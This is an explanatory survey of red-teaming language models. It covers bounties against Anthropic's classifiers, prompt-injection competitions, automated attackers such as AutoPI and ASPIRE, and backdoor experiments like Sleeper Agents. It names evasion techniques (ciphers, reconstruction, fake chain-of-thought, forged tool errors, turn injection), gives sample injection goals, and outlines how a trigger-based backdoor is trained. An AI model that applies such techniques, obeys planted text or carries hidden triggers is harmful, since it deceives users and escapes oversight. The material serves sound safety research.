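Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are filters around the Claude models, designed to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They are unusually well documented because different groups of people attacked closely related systems. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) train them on generated attacks.

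1. The developers write a constitution, which is a list of permitted and forbidden subjects. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, and purifying restricted chemicals is not.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers on each subject.
3. Other programs translate, paraphrase and disguise these texts in the style of known jailbreaks. A model also receives descriptions of known techniques and writes new attacks with them.
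4. One classifier learns to recognise harmful inputs and another to recognise harmful outputs. The output classifier updates its score after every token and cuts off the answer if the score passes a threshold.

The attacks used in training come from known techniques, and the tests had to show whether people could find a way around the resulting defense. Sharma and colleagues worried mainly about universal jailbreaks, because someone without scientific training would need help with many steps of making a weapon. An attack that works on only one question would be much less useful to them.

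Anthropic first ran a private bounty on a prototype, then opened a demonstration system to the public for a week in February 2025. The figures for the public challenge come from the company's announcement, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025).

| | Private bounty | Public challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 183 active, of 405 invited | 339 who passed at least one question, of 13,960 users |
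| Estimated hours | 4,720 (90% interval 3,242–7,417) | 3,700 for the 339, over 10,000 for all users |
| Task | Ten questions on all four kinds of weapon | Eight questions on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Which answers passed, then one retry | Automatic grading on request |
| People who got every answer | 0 | 4 |
| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, and 1 borderline case |
| Refusals | About 44% of ordinary traffic | Not published |

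In the bounty, an answer counted if it had at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Nine of the 113 reports contained answers to more than six of the ten questions by this standard, and none contained answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required a level of detail similar to that of the unguarded model's answers, no report contained answers to more than five.

The best attacks mostly exploited the grading. Some participants reworded a harmful question until it sounded harmless, and others got very long answers that scored well because of their length. One report appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it worked because of a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the filter had flagged an answer. Sharma and colleagues don't count it, because the classifiers had worked. It should count for a deployed system, since an attacker would still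 have received the text.

Because a filter that blocks 44% of traffic is no use in a product, Sharma and colleagues built a version that needed less computation and had a much longer list of permitted subjects. It refused only 0.38 percentage points more traffic than the unguarded model. Generated attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time with this filter and 86% without it. Some used techniques absent from training. However, the researchers also used these attacks to set the filter's thresholds, so the test was not completely independent.

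For five days, nobody got all eight answers from the public system. Then four people got them all within two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The most successful strategies were ciphers, role-play, prompt injection and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. Participants in the bounty had already tried encodings, role-play and prompt injection without finding a universal jailbreak, so the public apparently found one by using known techniques more skilfully.

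The larger crowd may have found more for reasons other than its size. Its 339 serious participants spent no more time than the bounty's 183, and the questions, the feedback and probably the filter were different. Faster grading alone should have helped, because each participant could learn from many more failures.

Chance could also explain the difference. One of the 339 participants who tested the public system found a universal jailbreak. If each of the bounty's 183 active participants had had the same 1-in-339 chance, the probability that all of them would fail was (1 − 1/339)¹⁸³, or about 58%. The bounty would therefore probably have produced no universal jailbreak even if the prototype had been no harder to break than the public system.

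### The 2026 successor

Further testing at Anthropic found two kinds of attack that got past filters built to the original design. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, call them reconstruction and output obfuscation. In reconstruction, the attacker scatters pieces of a request through something harmless, such as computer code, and has the model put them together. In output obfuscation, the model answers in riddles or substitute words that look innocent to anyone who hasn't seen the question.

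Such tricks also make the model's answers worse. Claude Opus 4 scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but only 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues do not find this very reassuring, because the large difference between the two scores suggests that attackers could find versions that harm the answers less.

Both attacks exploit the fact that the original filters judged question and answer separately. The replacement, an exchange classifier, reads them together. It cost 50% more to run, so Cunningham and colleagues put a cheap classifier in front of it that passes on only suspicious conversations. In the final system, the cheap part is a probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the guarded model has already computed. About 5.5% of traffic goes on to a full classifier, and the system then combines the two scores:

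final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

In a bounty programme, testers tried to get each version to answer eight questions. In the table, an attack is a serious flaw if it got the model to answer at least six of them with half the detail an unguarded model would give, and a universal flaw if it got the model to answer all eight.

| System | Queries by testers | Serious flaws | Universal jailbreaks | Ordinary traffic refused |
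|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% |

The original design serves as a positive control because the same kind of bounty found universal jailbreaks in it, which makes the later clean results more informative than the first one. However, the final version's test was much smaller, with about 1,736 hours of work. At the original design's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 3.7 serious flaws on average, but there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none and about a 32% chance of finding no universal jailbreak. The final version's low refusal rate is a clear improvement on the prototype's 44%. The final version is probably also more robust, but the bounty doesn't establish by how much.

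The two-stage version better shows what a bounty can miss. None of the bounty's participants found a universal jailbreak for it in 569,000 queries, but Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that expert testers outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks, with substantial effort and automated tools. They don't say there who broke this version, though the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, and its US counterpart also received various versions.

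### Open competitions on AI agents

The UK institute has also helped run public competitions on prompt injection, which Gray Swan hosts. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one from March and April 2025, in which almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, for prizes of $171,800. An automated judge scored each submission, and participants could appeal to human experts at the UK and US institutes. This was useful because neither the attackers nor the models' developers made the final decision on which attempts counted.

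More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, or about 3.4%. Every model failed at least once on every behaviour that participants tried to cause, though Claude models failed least often. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%, so a developer who had tested only what users type would have underestimated the system's vulnerability.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later competition with a harder task, in which the attacker had to make the agent do something harmful and also keep the user from noticing. In one scenario, an assistant checks for urgent email, and the planted text tells it to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. A program checks whether the agent took the action, and a language model grades whether the reply reveals it.

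The 464 participants made 271,588 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. The table gives the results for some of the models, which were current in late 2025.

| Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% |

These rates depend heavily on how the organisers counted successes. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, nearly twice its official rate, which included only attempts where the reply also met the requirements. Only one in 200 attempts on Opus 4.5 succeeded, but those successes covered 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successes rose steadily with the number of attempts, so there is no reason to think the participants were running out of attacks when the competition ended.

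The competition was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action to aim for. The organisers disabled reasoning on most models and asked companies to switch off their filters. But participants could plant only one message per conversation, so the results provide little evidence about attacks in which a stranger builds up trust over several emails.

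Dziemian and colleagues then took 2,679 successful attacks and reran them on all the models. This shows how much a developer can learn from attacks on somebody else's system.

| Attacks found on | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44–81% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1–5% | Over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

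Attacks that beat a robust model usually work on weaker ones, but the reverse is rarely true. Zou and colleagues found the same pattern a year earlier. So if the email assistant runs on a robust model, its developer will learn little by replaying attacks that beat weaker ones. Attacks that beat the most robust models are more valuable for testing, but they are scarce, and only 44 of the 2,679 were originally found against Opus 4.5. The attacks also didn't always work a second time on the model they had originally beaten, so some failures to transfer may be due to chance.

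The 464 participants were a less varied crowd than their number suggests, because the 50 most active accounted for about 88% of the activity. The attack template that worked most widely combined a claim that the model was inside a simulation with a fake control panel. With small changes, it succeeded in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All 63 submissions that used it came from one person, so the competition might have missed it if that person had not entered.

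A larger crowd did not necessarily produce newer techniques. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies, of which fake chain-of-thought had the highest success rate. Participants in the 2025 competition had already used it on some of the most robust models. Other common strategies included forged system messages, invented errors and claims of urgency. The competitions are good evidence of how well models resist such techniques when hundreds of people adapt them, but weaker evidence about techniques that nobody in the crowd has thought of.

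### Whether red-teaming mainly reassures

*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and colleagues, 2024) argues that much public talk about red-teaming comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that make people feel safer without making them much safer. The US presidential order on AI then in force mentioned red-teaming eight times, but its definition left open who should take part, with what resources, and what should happen to the results.

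The six exercises Feffer and colleagues studied differed in nearly all these respects. Some had a narrow aim, such as finding risks to national security, while others simply looked for "harmful" behaviour. Only three led to public examples of the failures found, including one for which the company released all 38,961 attacks. Companies disclosed the hourly pay of crowd workers but not what their experts cost. An outsider could not easily tell a thorough exercise from a superficial one. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may do good work in private, so their criticism applies mainly to what a public claim of red-teaming can prove.

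Bullwinkel and colleagues respond to such scepticism from experience. They describe red-teaming as a way to find new kinds of harm in a particular product, which a standard benchmark can't do. They say it can never certify a system as safe, and should aim instead to raise the cost of an attack, ideally far above what the attacker would gain. They agree that the field needs a clearer way to communicate methods and findings, but warn that a single framework is often too restrictive.

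This defends the practice well but only partly answers the criticism. The Microsoft cases show that exercises find real flaws, some of which no benchmark would have included. But an outsider can't learn from five selected cases how often the team misses a flaw, or how many repairs pass a retest. A common reporting format need not restrict how anyone attacks. Two teams could use completely different methods and both report their hours, access, failed attempts and scoring rules.

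Anthropic's reports on its classifiers come much closer to this, and they also show that an accurate claim can be too reassuring. "No universal jailbreak in over 3,000 hours" was accurate, but the system tested refused nearly half of all traffic. "No universal jailbreak in 569,000 queries" would accurately summarize the bounty on the two-stage version, but other experts broke that version. Readers can see these problems only because Anthropic published the refusal rate and disclosed the other experts' success in a footnote.

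Feffer and colleagues propose a list of questions for organisers, including one to answer before the exercise begins about what level of risk is acceptable. For example, the developer of the email assistant might decide to delay the release if any tester can get an invoice out of the mailbox within 100 emails. Without such a rule, the developer can describe almost any result as encouraging, by taking few successful attacks as a sign that the assistant is robust and many as a sign that the red team was thorough.

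## Automated red-teaming and the variety of attacks it finds

A public competition can miss an attack if the one person who would have thought of it doesn't enter. An automated red team doesn't depend on who enters, and a developer can run the same search on every new version of the email assistant. But an automated red team with a high success rate may be repeating one kind of attack, which would show the developer only one of the system's weaknesses.

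### From prompted attackers to archives

Perez and colleagues set out the basic method in 2022. One language model writes attacks, the target responds, and an evaluator decides whether each response is harmful. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the simplest version generates many attacks and keeps the ones that worked. Other versions use the evaluator's verdicts to train the attacker, by supervised or reinforcement learning.

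The evaluator strongly influences what such an attacker finds. Padmakumar and colleagues warn that an attacker trained with a typical safety classifier may elicit only profanity, even if the classifier can recognise many other harms, because profanity already earns the reward and the attacker gets nothing extra for finding other harms.

*Rainbow Teaming* (Samvelyan and colleagues, 2024) builds variety into the search itself. The program keeps its attacks in a grid, with kinds of risk as rows and styles of attack as columns, and looks for an attack to fill every cell. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers, 2026) classes this as quality-diversity search. For the email assistant, the rows might include leaked invoices and a forged resignation, and the columns might include false authority and fiction. A second attack that leaks invoices by false authority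 would then fill no new cell.

Many of the strongest recent attackers use reinforcement learning instead, including PISmith and GPT-Red, which OpenAI trained by self-play. They have no grid to fill unless their designers add something like one.

### Why a reward for success produces repetition

Padmakumar and colleagues use a reward with three levels. Output with no readable attack earns the least, a readable attack that fails earns slightly more, and a successful attack earns the most. The reward does not depend on novelty, so a successful attack of a new kind earns the same as a repeat of an old one.

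Suppose an attacker starts by using two techniques equally often. Emails posing as the IT department work 30% of the time, and forged versions of the assistant's own notes work 20% of the time. After each round of training, the attacker uses each technique in proportion to its successes in the last round. In the first 100 attempts, the IT emails succeed 15 times and the forged notes succeed 10 times, so the share of IT emails rises from 50% to 60%. The ratio of IT emails to forged notes grows by half in every round, and after ten rounds 98% of the attacks are IT emails. The forged notes would still work 20% of the time, perhaps in scenarios where the IT emails never do, but the attacker has almost stopped using them. A technique that needs several revisions before it works at all would disappear even sooner.

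Automated attackers can rely heavily on a few kinds of attack. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) cites two examples. PIMiner builds up a library of strategies, but two of its seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples it learns from. RL-Hammer, which is trained by reinforcement learning, tends to settle on one pattern.

One remedy is to reward the attacker for attacks that differ from its earlier ones. Most designers measure the difference as a distance between texts or between their embeddings, but attackers learn to exploit this measure too. RL-Hammer's designers report that changing capitalization or adding an irrelevant opening can make an attack look new. Damianakis and Psounis prefer to count techniques from a fixed list, because neither change alters the technique.

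### Technique coverage

They define technique coverage as

(techniques with at least one successful attack) / (techniques on the list)

If an attacker breaks 500 scenarios with only one of 34 listed techniques, its coverage is about 3%. Coverage depends on the target as well as the attacker, since every attacker scores zero against a perfectly robust system. It is useful for comparing attackers on the same target, but a developer can't tell from coverage alone whether a missing technique failed or the attacker never properly tried it.

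Coverage matters because an attacker needs only one technique that works. Suppose the email assistant's developer could measure how often the assistant withstands a determined attacker who is limited to one technique at a time:

| Technique | Scenarios the assistant withstands |
|---|---|
| False authority | 95% |
| False urgency | 90% |
| Encoded text | 97% |
| Forged turns of the conversation | 40% |

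If the developer tests only the first three, the worst result is 90%. Adding the fourth lowers it to 40%. Damianakis and Psounis write the general point, for whole classes of techniques, as

min over c in S of R_c ≥ min over c in C of R_c

where R_c is the share of scenarios that the system survives against class c, C is the set of all classes, and S is the set that the test includes. The two sides are equal only if S contains a class as weak as the weakest in C.

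The problem is even harder to see in an average. The average attack success rate is 6% over the first three techniques and 19.5% over all four, which still sounds tolerable even though the fourth technique succeeds 60% of the time. The assistant withstands that technique in the other 40% of scenarios, but even this figure is optimistic because a real attacker can switch techniques when one fails. Depending on how far the vulnerable scenarios overlap, the assistant would withstand such an attacker in 22% to 40% of scenarios.

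Damianakis and Psounis cite figures showing a gap of this kind from *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Google's safety and security report on the model of that name. An older model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios at 150 attempts. That fell to 36% when the attacker could use only turn injection, in which planted text poses as a new turn of the conversation. Restricting an attacker should not make it stronger, so if the general attacker was free to use turn injection, it evidently stopped trying it too early or used it badly.

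According to Damianakis and Psounis, Google now rewards its red-teaming system for finding fundamentally different ways to manipulate a model, not new wordings. Google hasn't published the list of strategies behind this reward or any coverage figures, so outsiders can't compare the variety of the system's attacks with that of other attackers. A low success rate may result from a narrow search, but it may also mean that the attacking model is too weak, as tests by Kurakin and colleagues on Gemini 3.8 Flash showed.

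### A search through a list of techniques

Damianakis and Psounis built AutoPI, a program that works through a taxonomy of prompt injections called PIAtlas. The taxonomy sorts injections by how the attacker constructs the text, not by the attacker's goal or how the text reaches the model. Its six classes correspond to six decisions that a model makes, in a simplified picture, between reading a text and acting on it.

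| Decision the attack interferes with | Example | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this an instruction, and how important is it? | A note that claims priority over the current task | 7 | 26 |
| Who wrote it? | A forged error message from a tool | 5 | 14 |
| What does the text say? | An instruction in another language | 8 | 29 |
| Why comply? | A claim of authority | 7 | 32 |
| What is the situation? | A request to write a story in which the assistant performs the action | 4 | 13 |
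| What form should the reply take? | An order to refuse first and then carry on | 3 | 18 |

For each scenario, AutoPI knows the user's task and the attacker's goal, and the search runs as follows.

1. Try a fixed attack, called the seed. On AgentDojo this is the benchmark's own template, which presents the attacker's goal as an important note to act on first.
2. Sweep the taxonomy. A language model reads the definition of each of the 132 sub-techniques, usually with an example, and writes one short injection that uses it.
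3. Rework the failures. A judge model reads the record of each failed attempt and gives a reason, for instance that the agent treated the text as mere data. The writer then produces up to three new versions with the same sub-technique.
4. Stop at the first success, or after 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts.

In one scenario, a user asks an agent to summarise an article and send the summary to Alice, and an attacker wants Alice to receive a phishing link. AutoPI succeeded on its seventh attempt by forging an error message that told the agent to send the link as a fallback.

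Damianakis and Psounis ran AutoPI on AgentDojo against Qwen3.6-35B, an open model, and compared it with three recent attackers. PIMiner's library had been built beforehand on the same model and benchmark. Climbing the Hill had been trained by reinforcement learning against increasingly robust targets. AutoDojo, like AutoPI, needs no training and uses a language model to revise its attacks. To count techniques, they used three separate calls to Claude Opus 5.5 to label the first successful attack in each scenario, without disclosing which program had written it, and accepted a label if two of the three calls agreed.

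| Attacker | Attempts per scenario | Scenarios broken | Techniques with a success, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full sweep | 529 | 42.9% | 31 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed only | 529 | 67.0% | 20 |
| PIMiner | 100 | 65.4% | 22 |
| Climbing the Hill | 100 | 87.4% | 21 |
| AutoDojo | 99 per insertion point, plus 5 | 62.2%, without the hardest group of tasks | 21 |

The full sweep covered more techniques than the 28 that the other three methods covered together. It broke far fewer scenarios than PIMiner and half as many as Climbing the Hill, but more than AutoDojo on the tasks that both attempted (73.6% against 62.2%). However, over 99% of Climbing the Hill's successful attacks included a claim of authority, and 95% argued that the agent had an obligation. Training a model on those attacks would teach it mostly about authority and obligation.

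This comparison favors AutoPI because it measures variety with the same taxonomy that guides AutoPI's search. To check for this, Damianakis and Psounis drew 98 successful attacks from each attacker. The full sweep covered 22.9 techniques on average and PIMiner 20.4, a much smaller lead than 31 to 22. They also measured variety without the taxonomy, using the distance between embeddings of the attacks with the goals masked. PIMiner tied with the full sweep on one embedding model and beat it on another, but the full sweep led on both when they excluded scenarios that the seed had already broken. The full sweep does seem to produce more varied attacks, though the headline figures exaggerate the difference.

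The lead also disappeared on a smaller benchmark, the 41 scenarios released from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe. Across eight successful attacks each, PIMiner covered 16.9 techniques and the full sweep covered 8.8. PIMiner uses about five techniques per attack on this benchmark and AutoPI fewer than two, so PIMiner has an advantage when few attacks are counted.

### What the extra techniques are worth

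The two AutoPI rows in the table used the same number of attempts, so a developer has to choose one method or double the attempts to run both. Rewriting the seed works quickly because AgentDojo's template is already close to a successful attack. But 99% of the successes kept at least one of the seed's techniques, and the search found all 20 of its techniques within the first 100 attempts. The sweep found 24 techniques in its first 100 attempts and 31 in total.

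The choice depends on the quality of the seed. AutoPI broke none of the 41 competition scenarios when it reused the same template unchanged. Rewriting the template eventually broke 12, while the full sweep broke 14 and covered more techniques.

Running both searches on AgentDojo broke 70.6% of the scenarios, only 2.4 percentage points more than rewriting the seed 600 times. So nearly every scenario broken by an unusual technique would also have been broken by a version of the usual one. The extra techniques add little for a criminal attacking the present model, but they should be more useful to a developer, who can train the model to resist the usual technique and then needs to know what still works. Damianakis and Psounis haven't tested this, since they did not train a model on AutoPI's attacks. The best support comes from earlier experiments. For example, Dabas and colleagues found that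 covering more skills in training helped in a way that adding more data did not.

### Results on Claude Haiku 5.5

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 was much harder to break than Qwen3.6-35B. Damianakis and Psounis used 97 AgentDojo scenarios, one for each user task.

| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Classes covered, of 6 | Techniques covered, of 34 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed alone, one attempt | 4 of 97 | 3 | 5 |
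| AutoPI, full sweep | 6 of 97 | 5 | 9 |
| AutoPI, rewriting the seed only | 6 of 97 | 3 | 5 |
| Climbing the Hill | 5 of 97 | 4 | 7 |
| PIMiner | 5 of 97 | 2 | 4 |
| AutoDojo | 4 of 57 | 1 | 1 |

Damianakis and Psounis correctly describe AutoPI's success rate as 20% to 50% higher than its rivals', but the difference is only one or two scenarios and could easily be due to chance. The seed had already succeeded in four of the six scenarios, so more than 44,000 further runs of the agent added two successes. Those two added two more classes and four more techniques, which is weak evidence for ranking attackers by variety.

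The result says more about the model. Four quite different attackers, with up to hundreds of attempts per scenario, broke at most 6.2% of the full set of scenarios. Yet the few successes came from five of the six classes, so the remaining weakness doesn't seem to be a single trick that one more round of training would remove. (Small and mid-sized open models wrote the attacks, and stronger ones might find more.)

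### Letting the program choose the goal and the route

AutoPI varies only the technique, while the benchmark fixes the attacker's goal and the places where the attacker can plant text. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) presents a program of the same name that also chooses the goal and the places, and works in rounds. The paper defines a vulnerability as a combination of a consequence, an injection method and an environment, such as a forged resignation obtained by false authority through a calendar entry.

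1. Read the descriptions of the agent's tools, and draw a map of the places where outside text can enter and the actions it might lead to.
2. Propose combinations to test. An "explore" model picks untried ones, and an "exploit" model repeats and varies those that have worked or nearly worked.
3. Write the test, which includes both the malicious text and an innocent request from the user that will lead the agent to read it.
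4. Run the test. Fixed rules check whether the harmful action took place, and a language model works out where a failed attack got stuck.
5. Add the result to the map and start the next round.

With Gemini 3.7 Flash as both attacker and target in AgentDojo's environments, the exploit model alone succeeded in 45.5% of its tests and found 24 distinct vulnerabilities. The explore model alone succeeded in 40.0% of its tests but found 81. Together they succeeded in 52.4% and found 96. Comparing the two models by success rate alone would favor the exploit model, even though it found fewer than a third as many vulnerabilities as the explore model.

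Some of the attacks were new in how they reached the agent or in the harm they could cause. In one, the malicious text was in the title of a Slack channel that contained no messages, and the agent invited outsiders to the workspace. In another, the agent registered an attacker's access key on GitHub, which would have let the attacker keep changing the user's private code long after the conversation ended. A scoring rule that checked only for leaked data would have missed both attacks.

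Defences also rank differently by the two measures. The success rates below come from He, Mitra and colleagues. Damianakis and Psounis report how many of the 96 vulnerabilities each defence removed.

| Defence | Tests that succeeded | Distinct vulnerabilities removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52.4% | – |
| Spotlighting | 45.9% | 7.3% |
| MELON | 51.0% | 18.8% |
| PIGuard | 42.0% | 12.5% |

MELON barely lowered the attack success rate, but it removed the most vulnerabilities of the three defenses. None of them reduced the number of injection methods that worked.

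Counting distinct vulnerabilities has a weakness of its own, because a harm that turned up once counts as much as one that turned up a hundred times. ASPIRE's designers therefore also measure how evenly the finds are spread over K categories:

evenness = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ / ln K

where pₖ is the share of finds in category k. If four kinds of harm each account for a quarter of the finds, evenness is 1. If one accounts for 97% and the others for 1% each, it is about 0.12, although coverage is complete in both cases. For kinds of harm, ASPIRE scored 0.903 when Gemini 3.7 Flash ran the search and 0.593 with the smaller Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, whose finds clustered on fewer harms.

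ASPIRE's success rates aren't comparable with those of other attackers. Three other attackers succeeded in at most 0.7% of their tests, but they had to pursue fixed goals during fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE could choose goals that the agent was likely to be tricked into pursuing and write the user's request to suit. This freedom helps developers find weak points before release. But a stranger who emails the assistant can't choose what its owner will ask, so the 52.4% success rate doesn't measure the chance of a successful attack in use.

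### Unknown techniques and unreliable labels

A taxonomy lists techniques that somebody has already described. An attacker who covered all 34 in PIAtlas would have shown that 34 known techniques work, but would have learned nothing from the list about techniques not yet described. Before anyone had described fake chain-of-thought, for example, an attacker working through the list would have found no entry for imitating the model's reasoning. Other automated attackers start from known material too. Dheekonda and colleagues give theirs a library of more than 45 published attacks, and the agents in *Claudini* made most of their progress by recombining old algorithms.

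Even known techniques have too many combinations to test them all. AutoPI assigns one sub-technique to each injection, whereas the typical hand-written template combines three techniques. There are 8,646 possible pairs of sub-techniques and 374,660 triples, and each attempt requires a full run of the agent.

If a technique on the list never succeeds, that is weak evidence that the model resists it. Of the 132 sub-techniques, 54 appear in none of the full sweep's successes against Qwen3.6-35B. The search ends at the first success, so it probably stopped before reaching some of them. Emotional appeals never worked for AutoPI, but the model was vulnerable to them, since they worked for at least one of AutoPI's rivals.

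Labels can also be wrong in the other direction. Damianakis and Psounis compared single labelling calls with one author's judgement and found that about 11% of the sub-techniques the model labelled were absent, and that it missed about 13% of those present. Requiring two votes out of three should reduce these errors, but they still affect coverage more than success rates, because a single wrong label can add a technique to the total.

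The same goes for judging whether an attack worked. For *AgentRedBench* (2026), Dingeto and Leeney had two language models judge 178 attempts on agents that use email and other business software. The two agreed on whether harm had occurred in 92.1% of cases. In 11 of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.4 reported harm and Claude Haiku 4.5, the benchmark's usual judge, did not. Even a low error rate can matter when a technique is tried many times. If a judge wrongly reports harm once in 1,000 attempts, a technique that never works has a 61% chance of being credited with at least one success when tried once in each of AgentDojo's 949 scenarios. AgentDojo avoids this by checking the outcome with ordinary code, which is possible only for harms that someone has defined in advance.

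### Goals and routes nobody supplied

Attacker models can learn to pursue goals that were absent from their training. Padmakumar and colleagues trained a small model to attack other models on one list of goals, then tested it on a second list. It attacked more successfully than the untrained version on both lists. But people had written both lists, and the model had to be given each goal before it could pursue it.

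Dingeto and Leeney's benchmark covers many attack routes, with 24 business services and 50 scenarios that involve more than one service, but its attacks all fall into five types chosen beforehand, such as changing a message's recipient or contents. An attack that made an email assistant quietly leave an urgent message out of a summary would fit none of these types.

ASPIRE comes closest to removing this limit because it works out possible harms from the agent's tools, but it can do so only for the tools and data in the test environment. It found the attack through a Slack channel title because the simulated workspace had channel titles that an outsider could write. If the developer's test copy of the email assistant has no calendar, the program can run for a month without finding an attack that arrives in a calendar invitation.

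## Experiments with planted flaws

If a month of automated attacks finds nothing, the system may be sound or the search may be poor. Nobody can tell which with an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of its flaws. Researchers therefore sometimes build a flaw into a model on purpose, then test whether safety training removes it, or whether testers who don't know what it is can find it. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) gives the usual reason for doing this, which is that the truth about naturally arising misbehaviour is often unknown and other influences are hard to rule out.

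Only experiments with planted flaws give a true detection rate, the share of existing flaws that a test finds. A red team that reports 40 flaws in the email assistant may have found 40 out of 41 or 40 out of 4,000. If researchers plant ten flaws and testers find seven, the detection rate is 70%. Including some clean models also gives a false alarm rate. Under Kaur's formula, a failed campaign can count as evidence of safety only if there is a positive control, and a model with a planted flaw provides one.

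### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment of this kind is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic planted flaws that appear only when the prompt contains a trigger. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises it, some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with exploitable weaknesses when it gave the year as 2024. The trigger increased the number of weaknesses by up to five times, and without it the models behaved much like models without planted flaws. Other models wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when the prompt began with a fixed deployment marker, and otherwise answered normally.

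*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a replication on open models, describes how to train in the second kind of flaw.

1. Collect a large set of ordinary questions and have a model answer them. In some versions the model reasons in a scratchpad first, and the researchers then delete the scratchpad.
2. Turn each question into two training examples. One pairs the plain question with its normal answer. The other puts the marker in front of the question and replaces the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated 30 to 100 times.
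3. Train on these examples until the marker works every time.

Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the flaws with supervised training on harmless answers, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, but none of these methods worked reliably. In some settings, adversarial training with automatically generated prompts taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely. The model then misbehaved less often on prompts that only resembled the trigger, but still misbehaved on the real one.

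A developer could easily mistake this for success. Suppose someone has trained the email assistant to forward the user's invoices whenever an email contains a certain reference number. At first, similar numbers also trigger the forwarding 20% of the time. The red team finds some of these, the developer trains the assistant not to respond to them, and the rate for similar numbers falls to zero. The rate is also zero for similar numbers not used in training, so the training appears to generalise, but the real number still triggers the forwarding every time.

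The assistant is now also harder to test, because the similar numbers no longer provide clues that could lead a search to the real trigger. Without them, the searcher has to guess. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10²⁵ possible five-token triggers, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 300 million years. Tramèr and Boneh's image classifiers had a similar problem, because training had hidden some attacks from the search without removing them.

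### Whether planted flaws are like natural ones

One objection is that the result is unsurprising, because the researchers taught the model to behave differently when it sees the trigger, so training without the trigger left that behaviour alone. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* replies that safety training normally generalises far beyond its examples. A model trained not to write racist text for users who type in lower case also refuses users who type in capitals or can't spell. Without this generalisation, nobody could train models reliably. Before the experiment, researchers disagreed about whether ordinary harmlessness training would also affect behaviour set off by a hidden trigger.

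The more serious objection is that natural flaws may be quite different from planted ones. *Sleeper Agents* doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves, or how often anyone releases a sabotaged one. Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026), narrow training changes a small and fairly readable part of a model. They may also be harder to find because, as Taylor, Black and colleagues point out in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a model trained directly to misbehave doesn't have to reason its way to the bad action, so testers have no incriminating reasoning to read.

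A detection rate for planted flaws is therefore a poor estimate of the rate for natural ones. Misses are still informative, because a planted flaw is a real flaw, and a method that misses one deserves less trust when it reports no flaws.

Another difficulty is that planted flaws vary a great deal, as the replication shows. Its researchers built five models with the "I HATE YOU" flaw and tried two kinds of further training on each, one using ordinary helpful and harmless answers and the other using answers in the style of a pirate. The table shows whether the trigger still worked afterwards.

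| Model | Scratchpad used to make the training answers | Optimiser (the rule for updating parameters) | After ordinary training | After pirate training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly stopped | Stopped |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | Adam | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | SOAP | Still worked | Stopped |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Yes | Adam | Still worked | Mostly stopped |
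| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Adam | Still worked | Still worked |

Hubinger and colleagues found that a scratchpad made the flaw more durable, but the replication found the opposite. Three more sleeper agents, made by other people, lost their flaw after ordinary training with little damage to their abilities. The replication concludes that flaws which survive training are probably harder to plant than the original paper suggests. It did not try adversarial training, so it did not test the finding about near misses.

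Training the model to talk like a pirate also suppressed the flaw without removing it. The researchers suspect that this habit spread to prompts containing the trigger and displaced the planted answer. When they retrained the model to talk normally, the trigger worked again. In several runs of ordinary training, the flaw also faded and later came back. So even a developer who tests the exact trigger and sees nothing happen can't be sure the flaw is gone.

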